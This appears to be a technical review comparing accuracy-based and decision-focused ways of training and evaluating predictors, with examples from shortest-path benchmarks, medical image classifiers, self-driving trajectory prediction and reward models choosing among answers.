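*Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (Lee, Jin and Lee, 2026) compares training methods on a standard artificial task, finding the lowest-cost path across a 5 × 5 grid with 40 edges. The true edge costs were polynomials of the features, but the predictor was linear, so it matched the true costs less well as the polynomial's degree rose. The table shows regret on test data as a percentage of the cost of the best paths, averaged over five runs. PEAR is the paper's own method.

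| Degree of the true costs | Squared error | SPO+ | PEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| 4 | 1.97% | 0.76% | 0.77% |
| 6 | 6.56% | 2.28% | 2.14% |
| 8 | 15.43% | 4.40% | 4.25% |

At degree 2, a linear model is nearly adequate and the choice of loss makes little difference. At degree 8, SPO+ removes more than two thirds of the regret. It also cuts regret from 2.3% to 0.8% on a degree-8 knapsack task (choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit).

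PEAR comes from a theorem relating regret to squared error. If the best decision changes smoothly with the predicted costs, the gradient of regret is P(ĉ − c), where P is a matrix and ĉ − c is the prediction error. The gradient of squared error is the prediction error itself, up to a constant. P rescales this error according to the curvature of the objective and keeps only the directions in which the decision can move without breaking a constraint.

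Suppose a company splits its vans between the two routes, and uneven splits cause congestion. The shares must add up to 1, so the company can only move vans from one route to the other, and only the difference between the two predictions matters. We can therefore remove the part of the error common to both routes, which is the average error. Predictions of 20 and 22 have errors of 10 and 10, so subtracting the average of 10 leaves 0 and 0. Predictions of 11.5 and 11 have errors of 1.5 and −1, so subtracting the average of 0.25 leaves 1.25 and −1.25.

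In purely linear problems the true gradient is still zero almost everywhere. Lee and colleagues therefore add a small quadratic term to the objective, and they can also restore some of the error that the projection removed. On the path task, PEAR and SPO+ differ by less than the variation between runs, but PEAR trained faster.

The gains look less certain on real data. Lee and colleagues also predicted returns for shares in large US companies between 2010 and 2024 and had an optimiser build portfolios from the predictions. Regret was 90.8% with squared error and 85.4% with PEAR, so both fell far short of what perfect foresight would have achieved. The difference of 5.4 percentage points is smaller than the standard deviation of PEAR's results across five runs, which was about 7 points.

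A predictor that suits one decision can also fail when the decision changes. Lee and colleagues changed the constraints after training. When they swapped the start and end points on the grid, squared error held up best and existing decision-focused methods got dramatically worse. Lee and colleagues suspect these methods had memorised good paths instead of learning each edge's cost. Squared error also held up best when portfolios could include bets on falling prices, but it did comparatively badly when they tightened the knapsack's limit.

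### The worst cases

A predictor with low average regret can still occasionally make disastrous decisions. In their 2026 paper, Mandi and colleagues therefore focus training on the worst 10% of regret. Their method, RESTRO, gives more weight to the examples whose loss is above the 90th percentile of their batch. The table shows the average regret in the worst 10% of 1,000 test cases, averaged over five runs.

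| Task | Squared error | SPO+ | RESTRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path, standard data | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Knapsack, standard data | 2.30 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Shortest path, long-tailed data | 5.36 | 11.04 | 4.99 |
| Knapsack, long-tailed data | 10.73 | 20.54 | 8.18 |

In the long-tailed path data, some edges cost a tenth of the usual amount 80% of the time and three times the usual amount otherwise, so their average cost is below the usual amount. On both long-tailed tasks, SPO+ had about twice the tail regret of squared error. Mandi and colleagues attribute this to SPO+ weighting all cases equally, but squared error does too, so this can't be the whole explanation. RESTRO did far better than SPO+ on these tasks, but on the path task its advantage over squared error was smaller than the variation between runs.

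Limiting the worst regret can favour a different choice from limiting the worst outcome. In one of their examples, route A always takes 30 minutes, while route B takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten and 5 minutes otherwise. In its worst 10% of cases, A has a regret of 25 minutes because B would have taken only 5. B's regret is never more than 10 minutes, so minimising tail regret favours B, even though B is slower on average (36.5 minutes) and has the longer worst-case time. An ambulance service would surely choose A. If a monitor's correct decisions cost nothing, its regret equals its cost, so the two goals are the same.

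### When ordinary training is enough

With linear costs, the optimiser needs only the average cost of each item, given what is known. Liu gives the reason in one line:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}[c^\top w \mid x] = \min_w \; \mathbb{E}[c \mid x]^\top w$$

The expected time for a route is the sum of the expected times for its roads, no matter how the times vary around those averages. Squared error is lowest when the predictor gives exactly these averages. So if the model is well specified, meaning it can represent the true relationship, and there is enough data, training on squared error leads to the best decisions even though the decisions play no part in training.

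The same reasoning applies to the choice between flagging a conversation and letting it through, which is why Elkan could wait until after training to take the costs into account.

The argument fails for nonlinear costs. Suppose a shop buys newspapers for 2 each and loses 10 for every sale it misses. By Liu's formula, it should order enough to meet demand on (10 − 2)/10 = 80% of days. Even a perfect forecast of average demand generally gives the wrong order size. The shop could solve this by training on regret, but it could also use ordinary methods to predict the 80th percentile of demand.

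Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, found that when the model is well specified, ordinary training can work better than training on decision cost because it needs less data. Their simplest example has one unknown, the value of x at which the best decision switches. In 500 simulations at each of many sample sizes n from 32 to 2,048, average regret fell roughly as 1/n with squared error and as 1/n^(2/3) with training on decision cost. At these rates, cutting regret to a hundredth takes 100 times as much data with squared error and 1,000 times as much with training on decision cost.

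The difference arises because training on decision cost discards information. If two neighbouring observations are at x = 0.10 and x = 0.15, every switching point between them gives the same decisions on the training data, so all of these switching points have the same training loss. Training on squared error uses the size of every observed cost, including those far from the switching point, to estimate where the switch should be.

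The general theorem has a parameter α that is larger when near-ties between the best decision and the next best are rarer. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bounds on regret are

$$n^{-\frac{1+\alpha}{2}} \;\text{ for ordinary training,} \qquad n^{-\frac{1+\alpha}{2+\alpha}} \;\text{ for training on decision cost}$$

When α = 1, these are the two rates from the simulation. When α = 0, near-ties can be arbitrarily common and both rates are 1/√n, so the advantage disappears.

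All this assumes a well-specified model. If the model is too simple, training on decision cost still converges to the best decisions that the model allows, while ordinary training may not. Hu and colleagues tested this on a 5 × 5 path problem in which the true costs were polynomials of degree 5. They used SPO+ because training on the exact decision cost was infeasible.

| Model | Better training loss |
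|---|---|
| Linear in the correct polynomial terms | Squared error |
| Linear in the raw features (too simple) | SPO+ |
| Flexible kernel model | Squared error |

The flexible model trained on squared error did almost as well as the model with the correct terms. A developer whose model is too simple can therefore switch to SPO+ or use a richer model, and the richer model may work better. SPO+ may have done worse with the flexible model partly because the researchers had to use a less exact training procedure for samples above 500.

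Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion for nonlinear costs in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*. One method they compared fits a probability distribution by maximum likelihood (choosing the parameters that make the data most probable) and then optimises the decision. Another chooses the parameters that lead to the lowest-cost decisions on the data. With a well-specified model and plenty of data, maximum likelihood is better, in that its regret is no more likely than the other method's to exceed any given level. The order reverses if the model is misspecified.

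This happens because regret near the best decision behaves like a squared error in the estimated parameters. Maximum likelihood estimates those parameters as precisely as any standard method can in large samples, so it also leads to lower regret. A third method picks the decision that would have performed best on the past data, without using the model. It ranked last when the model was well specified but first when the model was misspecified.

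Decision-focused training therefore makes most sense when the model is too simple to come close to the truth and there is a reason to keep it simple, such as letting people inspect it. Ordinary training is better when the model is flexible enough to come close, and often when the decision may change later.

### Cost weights that backfire

Developers more often put costs into training by weighting classes, so that errors on the important class add more to the loss. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training deep neural networks to recognise conditions on chest X-rays and vision transformers to classify small photographs from the CIFAR datasets. In most tests, one class counted 99 times as much as any other, as if missing a case of pneumonia were 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

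They ran each of two methods five times. Weighted training multiplies the loss on the important class by 99. Adjusting afterwards means training without weights and then correcting the probabilities. With two classes, a raw probability q becomes

$$\frac{99q}{99q + (1-q)}$$

so 5% becomes 84%. Choosing the more probable class after this correction is the same as flagging at a raw probability of 1%, which is the best threshold for a cost ratio of 99.

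The table shows the average weighted loss on test data (lower is better) and the average score of the final labels, which counts correct labels with the same weights (higher is better).

| Important class | Loss, weighted training | Loss, adjusting afterwards | Label score, weighted training | Label score, adjusting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (X-ray) | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
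| Cardiomegaly (X-ray) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (X-ray) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (X-ray) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Weighted training had a higher loss than adjustment in every comparison, even though it was trained to minimise that loss. In every row except infiltration, the worst of the five runs with adjustment had a lower loss than the best run of weighted training. The same was true in a seventh test, in which rarer conditions had larger weights.

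These figures come from the point in each run that did best on the test data, so they overstate how well both methods perform. This selection does not explain the pneumonia result, because adjusting afterwards was better in every run at every stage of training.

The effect on decisions was smaller. For cats, the loss fell by 27% but the label score rose by only 0.001, and for two of the X-ray conditions the label score did not change. This makes sense because a better probability changes the label only if it crosses the threshold.

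Unweighted training did better than weighted training only because of the adjustment. Without it, unweighted training ignores the costs altogether, and Autor and colleagues found that it then did significantly worse than weighted training.

### Choosing and learning

Autor and colleagues explain their results by separating the classifier's task into learning how probable pneumonia is for a given X-ray and choosing an answer given that probability. Weights of 99 to 1 are right for choosing, because they push the answer towards pneumonia, but they also reduce how much the loss falls when the classifier learns to tell cases apart. With these weights, the best answer is 96% for an X-ray with a 20% chance of pneumonia and 99% for one with a 50% chance. These answers are so close that learning the difference between the two X-rays hardly lowers the loss.

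For example, suppose half of a group of X-rays have a 20% chance of showing pneumonia and the other half have a 50% chance. A model that cannot tell the two halves apart gives every X-ray a 35% chance. Learning to tell them apart lowers the ordinary log loss by 0.051 per X-ray. With weights of 99 to 1, scaled to average 1, learning this distinction lowers the loss by only 0.003. If the chances are instead 0.5% and 3%, on either side of the 1% threshold, the loss falls by 0.0050 without weights and 0.0041 with them.

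So the weights mostly remove the benefit of learning distinctions that don't affect the decision. With unlimited data and a perfect training procedure, weighted training would do at least as well as unweighted training on the weighted loss, so the harm must come from how real networks learn from limited data. Autor and colleagues note that gradient descent follows the local slope of the loss, which the weights distort. Perhaps a network has to learn what a diseased lung looks like from the easier distinctions before it can make the fine ones near the threshold. They also concede that weighted training might be better when early learning is very easy, because the weights increase the benefit of learning at extreme probabilities.

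There may be a simpler statistical explanation. Only about 0.3% of the training images show pneumonia, and giving so few images a large weight makes the estimates noisier. Autor and colleagues consider a related explanation, that unweighted estimates are more precise, but object that, if so, unweighted training should do better even without the adjustment. This objection doesn't seem to follow, because even a very precise estimate of the ordinary probability needs adjusting before it can do well on a weighted loss. Their experiments show that weighting did harm, but don't establish why.

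### Reconciling the two sets of results

SPO+ can remove two thirds of the regret on one task, while class weights make results worse on another, partly because the models differ in flexibility. The linear predictors in the path benchmark could not fit costs of degree 8, so concentrating on the errors that changed the decision helped. The image networks are far more flexible, and Hu and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary training should do well with such models.

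Class weighting also differs from training on regret. The SPO+ loss is zero once the right decision wins by a sufficient margin, but a weighted log loss still depends on the exact probabilities, even for X-rays where the decision is clear. Autor and colleagues therefore did not test SPO+, and the gains from SPO+ are not evidence for class weights.

Safety classifiers built on large language models resemble the image networks more than the linear predictors, so ordinary training followed by a cost-based threshold seems the better default for them. A linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, is closer to the path benchmark and might gain more from decision-focused training. Both suggestions are extrapolations, because none of these researchers tested either kind of system.

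### Evaluating predictors by their decisions

Hu and colleagues and Elmachtoub and colleagues favour ordinary training under certain conditions because it leads to lower regret, and Autor and colleagues favour it because it leads to a lower weighted loss. All of them compared training methods using a decision-weighted measure, so their results do not support ranking predictors by accuracy or squared error.

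The flatness of regret is also much less of a problem in evaluation, since comparing two finished predictors does not require a gradient, but it does make the comparison noisier. If two predictors lead to the same decision in 98% of test cases, only the other 2% show which has the lower regret, so the test set has to be large or contain many close calls. Liu makes a similar point about collecting training data. In the example where the best choice changes at x = 1, observations near 1 are much more useful than those above 4. But a test set made up mostly of close calls needs reweighting before its average regret can be used to estimate regret in ordinary use.

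The result also depends on how predictions are turned into decisions. In the pneumonia test, the unweighted network comes first if the evaluator adjusts its probabilities and last if the evaluator uses them as they are. A fair comparison gives each predictor the threshold or adjustment that suits it best, chosen on separate data, unless the operator will have to use the raw scores. Changing the constraints alone reversed the order of the methods on the grid, so a developer who wants to use one reward model both to filter answers and to choose among them should measure its regret separately for each use.

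## Trajectory prediction judged by its effect on driving

A self-driving car acts on predictions many times a second, and researchers can simulate the results. They can therefore check directly whether the most accurate predictor also leads to the best decisions.

In a typical self-driving car, a perception module locates nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians. A trajectory predictor then forecasts where each will go over the next few seconds, and a planner chooses a path and speed that keep the car clear of them. Many predictors give several possible paths for each road user, with a probability for each.

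The usual accuracy measures are distances. If a road user is at position y_t after t time steps and the forecast was ŷ_t, the average and final displacement errors over T steps are

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y_t - y_t\rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat y_T - y_T\rVert$$

When a predictor forecasts several paths, benchmarks often score only the one closest to the truth, using metrics called minADE and minFDE. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Closing the Loop* that only 8 cm separate the top 20 entries on a leaderboard run by the self-driving company Waymo.

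### Two errors of one metre

Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian at the kerb and brakes only if the forecast puts the pedestrian in its path. The table shows three forecasts, each with a final displacement error of one metre.

| Where the pedestrian ends up | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m outside the car's path | 0.5 m inside it | The car brakes needlessly |
| 0.5 m inside the car's path | 0.5 m outside it | The car may hit the pedestrian |
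| 5 m outside the car's path | 6 m outside it | No effect |

The first error is a false alarm, the second is a miss, and the third does no harm. FDE gives all three the same weight.

### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, propose giving more weight to forecast errors that matter for planning. They begin with a formula for the cost of a driving plan, which adds up terms such as distance to the goal, steering and acceleration effort, and closeness to other road users' current and forecast positions. They then estimate the weight of each term by finding the values that make recorded driving look close to optimal.

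Next, they compute how much the cost would change if the forecast for road user a moved slightly. This sensitivity, g_a, is the size of the cost's gradient. Finally, they multiply each road user's error by a weight that depends on the sensitivity. With one of their suggested weightings, the planning-informed ADE for N road users is

$$\text{piADE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{a}\left(1+\frac{g_a}{\sum_{a'} g_{a'}}\right)\text{ADE}_a$$

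Suppose a cyclist has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a distant pedestrian has 0.1, so their weights are 1.9 and 1.1. A predictor that is one metre off for the cyclist and exactly right for the pedestrian has an average weighted error of 0.95. If the errors are the other way round, it is 0.55. The unweighted average is 0.5 in both cases.

These weights lie between 1 and 2, so an error about one road user counts at most twice as much as the same error about another. That is a small range if one error leads to a collision and the other has no effect.

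Ivanovic and Pavone first tested the method in a simulation with another vehicle coming head-on. Two forecasts had the same ADE, but one veered into the car's path and the other veered away. Their sensitivities were 0.90 and 0.21, against 0.57 for the other vehicle's true path. In this test, the weight was 1 plus any amount by which the forecast's sensitivity exceeded that of the true path. The first forecast got a weight of 1.33 and the second got 1, so the first scored a third worse. (The paper gives the difference as 25%, which is how much lower the second score is than the first.)

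This weighting penalises the less dangerous error more. A forecast that veers away when the real vehicle does not could hide a collision, yet it gets the lowest possible weight. If the weight depended on the size of the difference regardless of direction, the two forecasts would get 1.33 and 1.36, and the one that hides the danger would score slightly worse.

The researchers also used nuScenes, a set of 1,000 recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. Plans that minimised the learned cost stayed close to the human driver's path, and their largest deviation averaged less than 0.7 metres in each direction. The sensitivities sensibly highlighted road users such as a jaywalking pedestrian and a merging car. Trajectron++, a leading predictor at the time, made its most accurate forecasts for the vehicles that mattered most to the plan. But no car drove on the forecasts in these tests, so the tests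 do not show that predictors with better weighted scores lead to better driving.

### Putting the weights into training

McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues (2022), in *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving*, used similar weights to train predictors and then tested how well a simulated car drove. To find the weight for one pedestrian, they run the car's controller on everyone's recorded path and note what it does. They then replace that pedestrian's path with one sampled from the predictor and run the controller again. After ten such samples, the largest change in the controller's output becomes the weight w_n, and training maximises

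$$\sum_n w_n \log q(y_n \mid x)$$

where q(y_n | x) is the probability that the predictor gave to the path the pedestrian really took. A pedestrian behind the car usually has a weight near zero. Unlike the weighting in the head-on test, this one counts changes in both directions, so it also covers forecasts that hide a collision.

The test consisted of 100 simulated drives along a road where pedestrians sometimes crossed.

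| Training objective | Collisions | ADE | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 11 | 2.09 m | 9.97 m/s |
| Weighted by the largest change in control | 1 | 2.14 m | 9.46 m/s |
| Weighted by the average change in control | 7 | 2.29 m | 8.86 m/s |
| Weighted by the controller's gradient | 4 | 1.98 m | 9.53 m/s |
| Error in the control output only | 14 | 3.48 m | 10.45 m/s |
| No training: true probabilities of the pedestrians' paths | 2 | 1.58 m | 10.54 m/s |

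Someone choosing between the first two predictors by ADE would pick the one with ten more collisions. The difference between 11 collisions and 1 is unlikely to be due to chance, but 100 drives are too few to distinguish 1 collision from 2 or 4. The weighted predictor also made the car about 5% slower, so some of the safety gain may come from the car driving more cautiously overall.

Training only on the error in the control output gave the worst result. It did worse than unweighted training even on control error, the quantity it was meant to reduce. With this objective, the predictor learns nothing from forecast errors that leave the controller's output unchanged.

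Weighting helped in the experiments by McAllister and colleagues, although class weights did harm in those by Autor and colleagues. One reason may be that McAllister and colleagues made pedestrians cross more often in the test than they did in the training data. Extra weight on pedestrians who might cross would partly correct for this, even if the weights were chosen without considering control.

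### Accuracy on recordings and accuracy while driving

These weighted measures still compare forecasts with recorded traffic, an approach called open-loop evaluation. In closed-loop evaluation, a car uses the forecasts to drive, and its actions affect what happens next. Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, compared the two approaches for eight predictors, from a rule that assumes everyone keeps a constant velocity to large neural networks. They trained the learned predictors on data from a traffic simulator, then let a car drive in the same simulator with either a simple planner or a more sophisticated one. The driving score averaged safety, comfort and speed.

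ADE on the fixed dataset had no significant correlation with the driving score. With the sophisticated planner, the car tended to drive better when the predictor had larger errors, though this could be chance. When Tran and colleagues instead measured ADE while the car was driving, lower error went with better driving for both planners.

They attribute this to a "dynamics gap". Suppose one predictor expects a cyclist to pull out, so the car slows down and the cyclist pulls out. With another predictor, the car keeps going and the cyclist waits. A recording contains only one of these outcomes, so it cannot show how accurate each predictor would be in the situations its own predictions help create. Training a policy on a reward model's scores raises a similar problem, because the training changes the answers the policy produces.

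The next table shows how much three changes to the error measure improved its correlation with driving.

| Change | Simple planner | Sophisticated planner |
|---|---|---|
| Count only road users who may affect the car's plan | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Count the best of several forecast paths | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Measure the error while the car drives | 0.77 | 1.16 |

Measuring prediction error only on the relevant road users helped far less than measuring it while driving. This is evidence against relying on planning-aware weights alone, though Tran and colleagues tested only a crude version, which either counts a road user fully or ignores it. Error measured while driving has limited practical use, because anyone who can measure it already has a simulation and can score the driving itself.

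The driving score also depended on how long a predictor took to run, which displacement error does not measure. With the sophisticated planner running in real time, the constant-velocity rule took 1 millisecond and scored 0.753, while LaneGCN, a neural network, took 24 milliseconds and scored 0.637. When the researchers slowed the simulator thirtyfold to give the planner more time, the constant-velocity rule scored 0.761 and LaneGCN scored 0.742.

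### A score that adapts to the scene

*Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score, ED-Eva, that is meant to track driving performance more closely but does not weight errors by their effect on a plan. It rewards accurate predictions in simple scenes and diverse predictions in critical ones, on the grounds that a planner at a busy junction needs to know everything a nearby road user might do.

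To measure diversity, they fit a mixture of bell curves to the predicted positions at each time step and compute the mixture's covariance matrix Σ, which describes the overall spread. Diversity is the average of √det Σ over time steps and predictions, where √det Σ is proportional to the area of an ellipse around the predicted positions. In one scene, a tight bundle of paths scored 0.056 and a wide fan scored 0.346.

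A neural network estimates the probability P_c that a scene is critical from the recent motion of the car and its nearest neighbours. It had a precision of 89% on simulated scenes that it had not trained on. The final score is

$$\text{ED-Eva} = P_c \times \text{diversity} - (1-P_c)\times \text{ADE}$$

Da and colleagues ran one planner with three predictors on 9,059 nuScenes scenarios. The table shows how each measure correlates with overall driving performance. Displacement errors are negated, so a useful measure should correlate positively.

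| Measure | MTR | Autobot | Wayformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −ADE | −0.34 | −0.37 | −0.40 |
| −FDE | −0.35 | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| Diversity alone | −0.59 | +0.61 | −0.59 |
| ED-Eva | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.18 |

Only ED-Eva correlates with driving performance in the right direction for all three predictors, but the correlations are weak, accounting for 3% to 7% of the variation in performance. The displacement errors correlate more strongly but in the wrong direction, meaning the car tended to drive better in scenes where the forecasts were worse. This could be because slow traffic is easy to forecast but the car makes little progress in it.

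Each correlation is calculated across different scenes with the same predictor. It therefore tests whether a measure separates good drives from bad ones, not whether it identifies the better predictor. ED-Eva adds an area to a distance, so switching from metres to feet would change the balance between them. A predictor could also raise its diversity score by scattering implausible paths across the road. Da and colleagues suggest limiting the spread to what is physically possible, which would only partly solve this problem.

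### When the planner changes

A score based on driving depends on the planner as well as the predictor. Bouzidi and colleagues paired the same predictors with two planners and scored the driving from 0 to 1 in 50 scenes where the car had to interact with other road users. One planner used only the most probable path for each road user, while the other prepared separate plans for different possibilities.

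| Predictor | minADE | Single-path planner | Branching planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 0 m | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.50 m | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| MTR | 0.60 m | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 m | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Autobot | 0.60 m | 0.585 | 0.790 |
| Simple physics | 2.23 m or more | 0.697 | 0.748 |

The simple physics rules tied for best among the real predictors with the first planner and were worst with the second. Wayformer had the lowest error but was not the best with either planner. MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters than MTR and did at least as well with both planners. With 50 scenes, a 2% collision rate is a single collision, so many of these differences could be due to chance. The choice of planner made a larger difference, and even the simple physics rules with the branching planner did about as well as perfect foresight with the single-path planner.

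Ivanovic and Pavone score predictors with a general driving cost rather than a particular planner, because other teams use different planners and a bad result could be caused by the planner. McAllister and colleagues instead use the controller that will run in the car. The results of Bouzidi and colleagues favour the second approach for a team choosing a predictor for its own car. If two planners rank the predictors differently, no single ranking can be right for both. A general score makes more sense for a public benchmark, where nobody knows which planner will use the forecasts.

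A planner-specific score can also hide faults that matter later. With the single-path planner, a predictor could get every path except the most probable one wrong without affecting the driving. Those errors would matter if the team switched to the branching planner. Teams that expect to change planners should keep checking the accuracy of all the forecast paths and repeat the driving test after each change.

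### What closed-loop simulation adds and costs

Closed-loop tests capture how small errors build up. A car that drifts slightly off course has to recover from a situation that no human driver recorded. The reactions of other road users may matter less than the explanation by Tran and colleagues suggests. Bouzidi and colleagues found a mismatch between prediction accuracy and driving performance even though the surrounding traffic only replayed a recording. *NAVSIM* (2024), which compares scores for whole planners, also found that making the traffic reactive had little effect on the correlation between open-loop and closed-loop results.

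The main drawback is computing time. A 15-second drive with ten decisions a second takes 150 steps, which have to run one after another. Tran and colleagues had to leave two predictors out of their driving tests because the predictors were too slow. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* that testing a model on CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, takes hours, and that the same model's score can vary by about 5 points out of 100 between runs. The weights of McAllister and colleagues also take a lot of computation. With 20 pedestrians and ten samples each, every training example needs 201 runs of the controller. Driving test results also depend on how realistic the simulated road users are.

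Better open-loop scores can replace some of this work. Wang and colleagues collected published results for complete driving systems. For these systems, displacement error is the distance between the system's planned path and the recorded one. Among seven systems, displacement error had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the closed-loop score, in the expected direction but far from significant. Among eight systems, a NAVSIM score that rewards progress and penalises collisions and leaving the road had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score.

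One exception was SafeDrive, which ranked first of the eight on all the safety measures but only fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. But they also say that slow driving is reported separately under the scoring rules for this comparison, so their explanation is doubtful.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, propose a compromise between open-loop and closed-loop testing. They score a planner's four-second plan from a real recorded scene, then test the planner again from artificial views rendered in advance, giving the most weight to the views closest to where the first plan ended. This tests whether the car can recover from its own deviations while still allowing the scenes to run in parallel. Across 83 planners, the method explained 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores,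 compared with 70% for the best open-loop alternative. It used a sixth as many simulation steps as a full closed-loop test. Average displacement error (ADE) had almost no correlation with the closed-loop scores.

Prediction accuracy can be enough to compare versions of the same model. Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) found that as one family of models grew and trained on more data, lower prediction loss was associated with better driving in closed-loop tests. A developer deciding whether to scale up an existing model could therefore use prediction loss as a guide. For candidates with different designs, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends at least one score from real recordings and one closed-loop test with reactive traffic. A team could use the first to discard weak candidates and simulate only the rest.

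## Reward models and AI judges that choose among answers

Best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n sampled answers, is simpler than driving because one choice doesn't affect the next. The regret is the true worth of the best sampled answer minus that of the chosen one.

Most benchmarks instead measure pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs ranked correctly. Suppose three answers are truly worth 0, 0.5 and 1. Reward model A swaps the bottom two, and reward model B swaps the top two.

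| | Answers from highest to lowest score (true worth) | Pairs right | Worth of chosen answer | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 1, 0, 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward model B | 0.5, 1, 0 | 2 of 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both models have the same pairwise accuracy, but A loses nothing, while B does no better than a random choice, which would also average 0.5.

The difference disappears with best-of-two, where the system samples only two of the three answers at random. Each model then makes a mistake a third of the time, and each mistake loses 0.5. With a larger n, the samples usually include a good answer, so mistakes among the poor ones matter less and mistakes near the top matter more.

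Razin and colleagues proved that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-n. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, studied reward models that misjudge few pairs of the policy's typical answers. They showed that with such a reward model and a well-chosen n, best-of-n is optimal for win rate, the chance that the chosen answer beats another answer from the policy. But they also showed that the loss in true reward can still be large.

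The earlier example of the confident opening shows why. If one answer in a thousand is bad but gets the top score, only about 0.2% of pairs include such an answer, so pairwise accuracy can be 99.8%. Best-of-16 still picks a bad answer on 1.6% of prompts. This lowers the win rate by at most 1.6 percentage points, but the harm could be severe if the bad answers contain dangerous medical advice. With best-of-1,000, the system would pick a bad answer on 63% of prompts. Sriraman and Block propose a variant of best-of-n that penalises answers the policy was unlikely to produce, which stops the win rate from falling as n grows.

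### A benchmark with a best-of-n test

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *RMB*, argue that pairwise accuracy does not directly test a reward model's job, which is to reward good answers. They collected over 3,000 prompts from real users, generated answers with 14 language models and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5. Besides a pairwise test, they built a best-of-n test from lists that contain one winning answer and two to five worse ones. A reward model passes a list only if it ranks the winner above every loser:

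$$\text{best-of-n accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\prod_{j} g(\text{winner}_i, \text{loser}_{ij})$$

Here M is the number of lists, and g is 1 if the reward model ranks the winner above that loser and 0 otherwise. *RMGAP* (2026), a newer benchmark, also reports both kinds of accuracy and counts a prompt as failed if the model makes any ranking error on it.

The table shows some of the results from Zhou and colleagues, who tested helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

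| Reward model | Helpfulness, pairs | Helpfulness, lists | Harmlessness, pairs | Harmlessness, lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.8% | 70.5% | 76.4% | 51.8% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 63.9% | 81.4% | 68.2% |
| Eurus-RM-7b | 81.8% | 67.9% | 69.3% | 54.3% |
| ArmoRM | 78.7% | 63.6% | 66.3% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.3% | 53.6% | 66.1% | 29.9% |

ArmoRM and Gemini 1.5 Pro score almost the same on harmlessness pairs but 20 points apart on lists. This can happen if their errors are spread differently across the lists. A model with a 66% chance of judging each pair correctly, independently of the others, would pass a list with three losing answers only 29% of the time (0.66³). If the same number of errors were concentrated in a few lists, the model would pass many more.

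The choice of test hardly changed the ranking of the reward models for helpfulness, where the rank correlation between the two tests was 93%. For harmlessness, the correlation was 65%. That figure is a little doubtful because two of the 19 models each have the same score on both harmlessness tests to three decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

Zhou and colleagues then had reward models choose among five answers to prompts from other benchmarks, and checked which test best predicted the quality of the chosen answers. The best-of-n test generally predicted it better than the pairwise test, and RewardBench, an older pairwise benchmark, predicted it poorly. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (2025), reports a correlation of 0.87 between its scores and best-of-n performance on other tasks. Zhou and colleagues did not train any policies, so their check does not show which reward models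 are best for training.

Best-of-n accuracy reflects the real decision more closely than pairwise accuracy does, but it still counts all wrong choices alike. If the best answer is worth 1, choosing one worth 0.99 counts as the same failure as choosing one worth 0.

### How much of the possible gain a judge recovers

The recovery rate takes the size of each mistake into account. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, defines it as

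$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{worth of judge's choice} - \text{worth of random choice}}{\text{worth of best choice} - \text{worth of random choice}}$$

with each term averaged over all prompts. This equals 1 minus the judge's regret divided by the regret of choosing at random. In the three-answer example, reward model A has a recovery of 100% and B has a recovery of 0%.

Landesberg studied AI judges, which are language models that score answers according to written instructions and can serve as reward models. The main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Different versions of Llama wrote four answers to each prompt. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and a stored reference label stood in for each answer's true worth.

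Across all prompts and answers, the judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the labels, but the recovery rate was only 21.0%. The judge picked the best answer on 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for random choice. Landesberg notes that teams often consider a correlation of about 0.5 good enough to start using a judge to choose answers.

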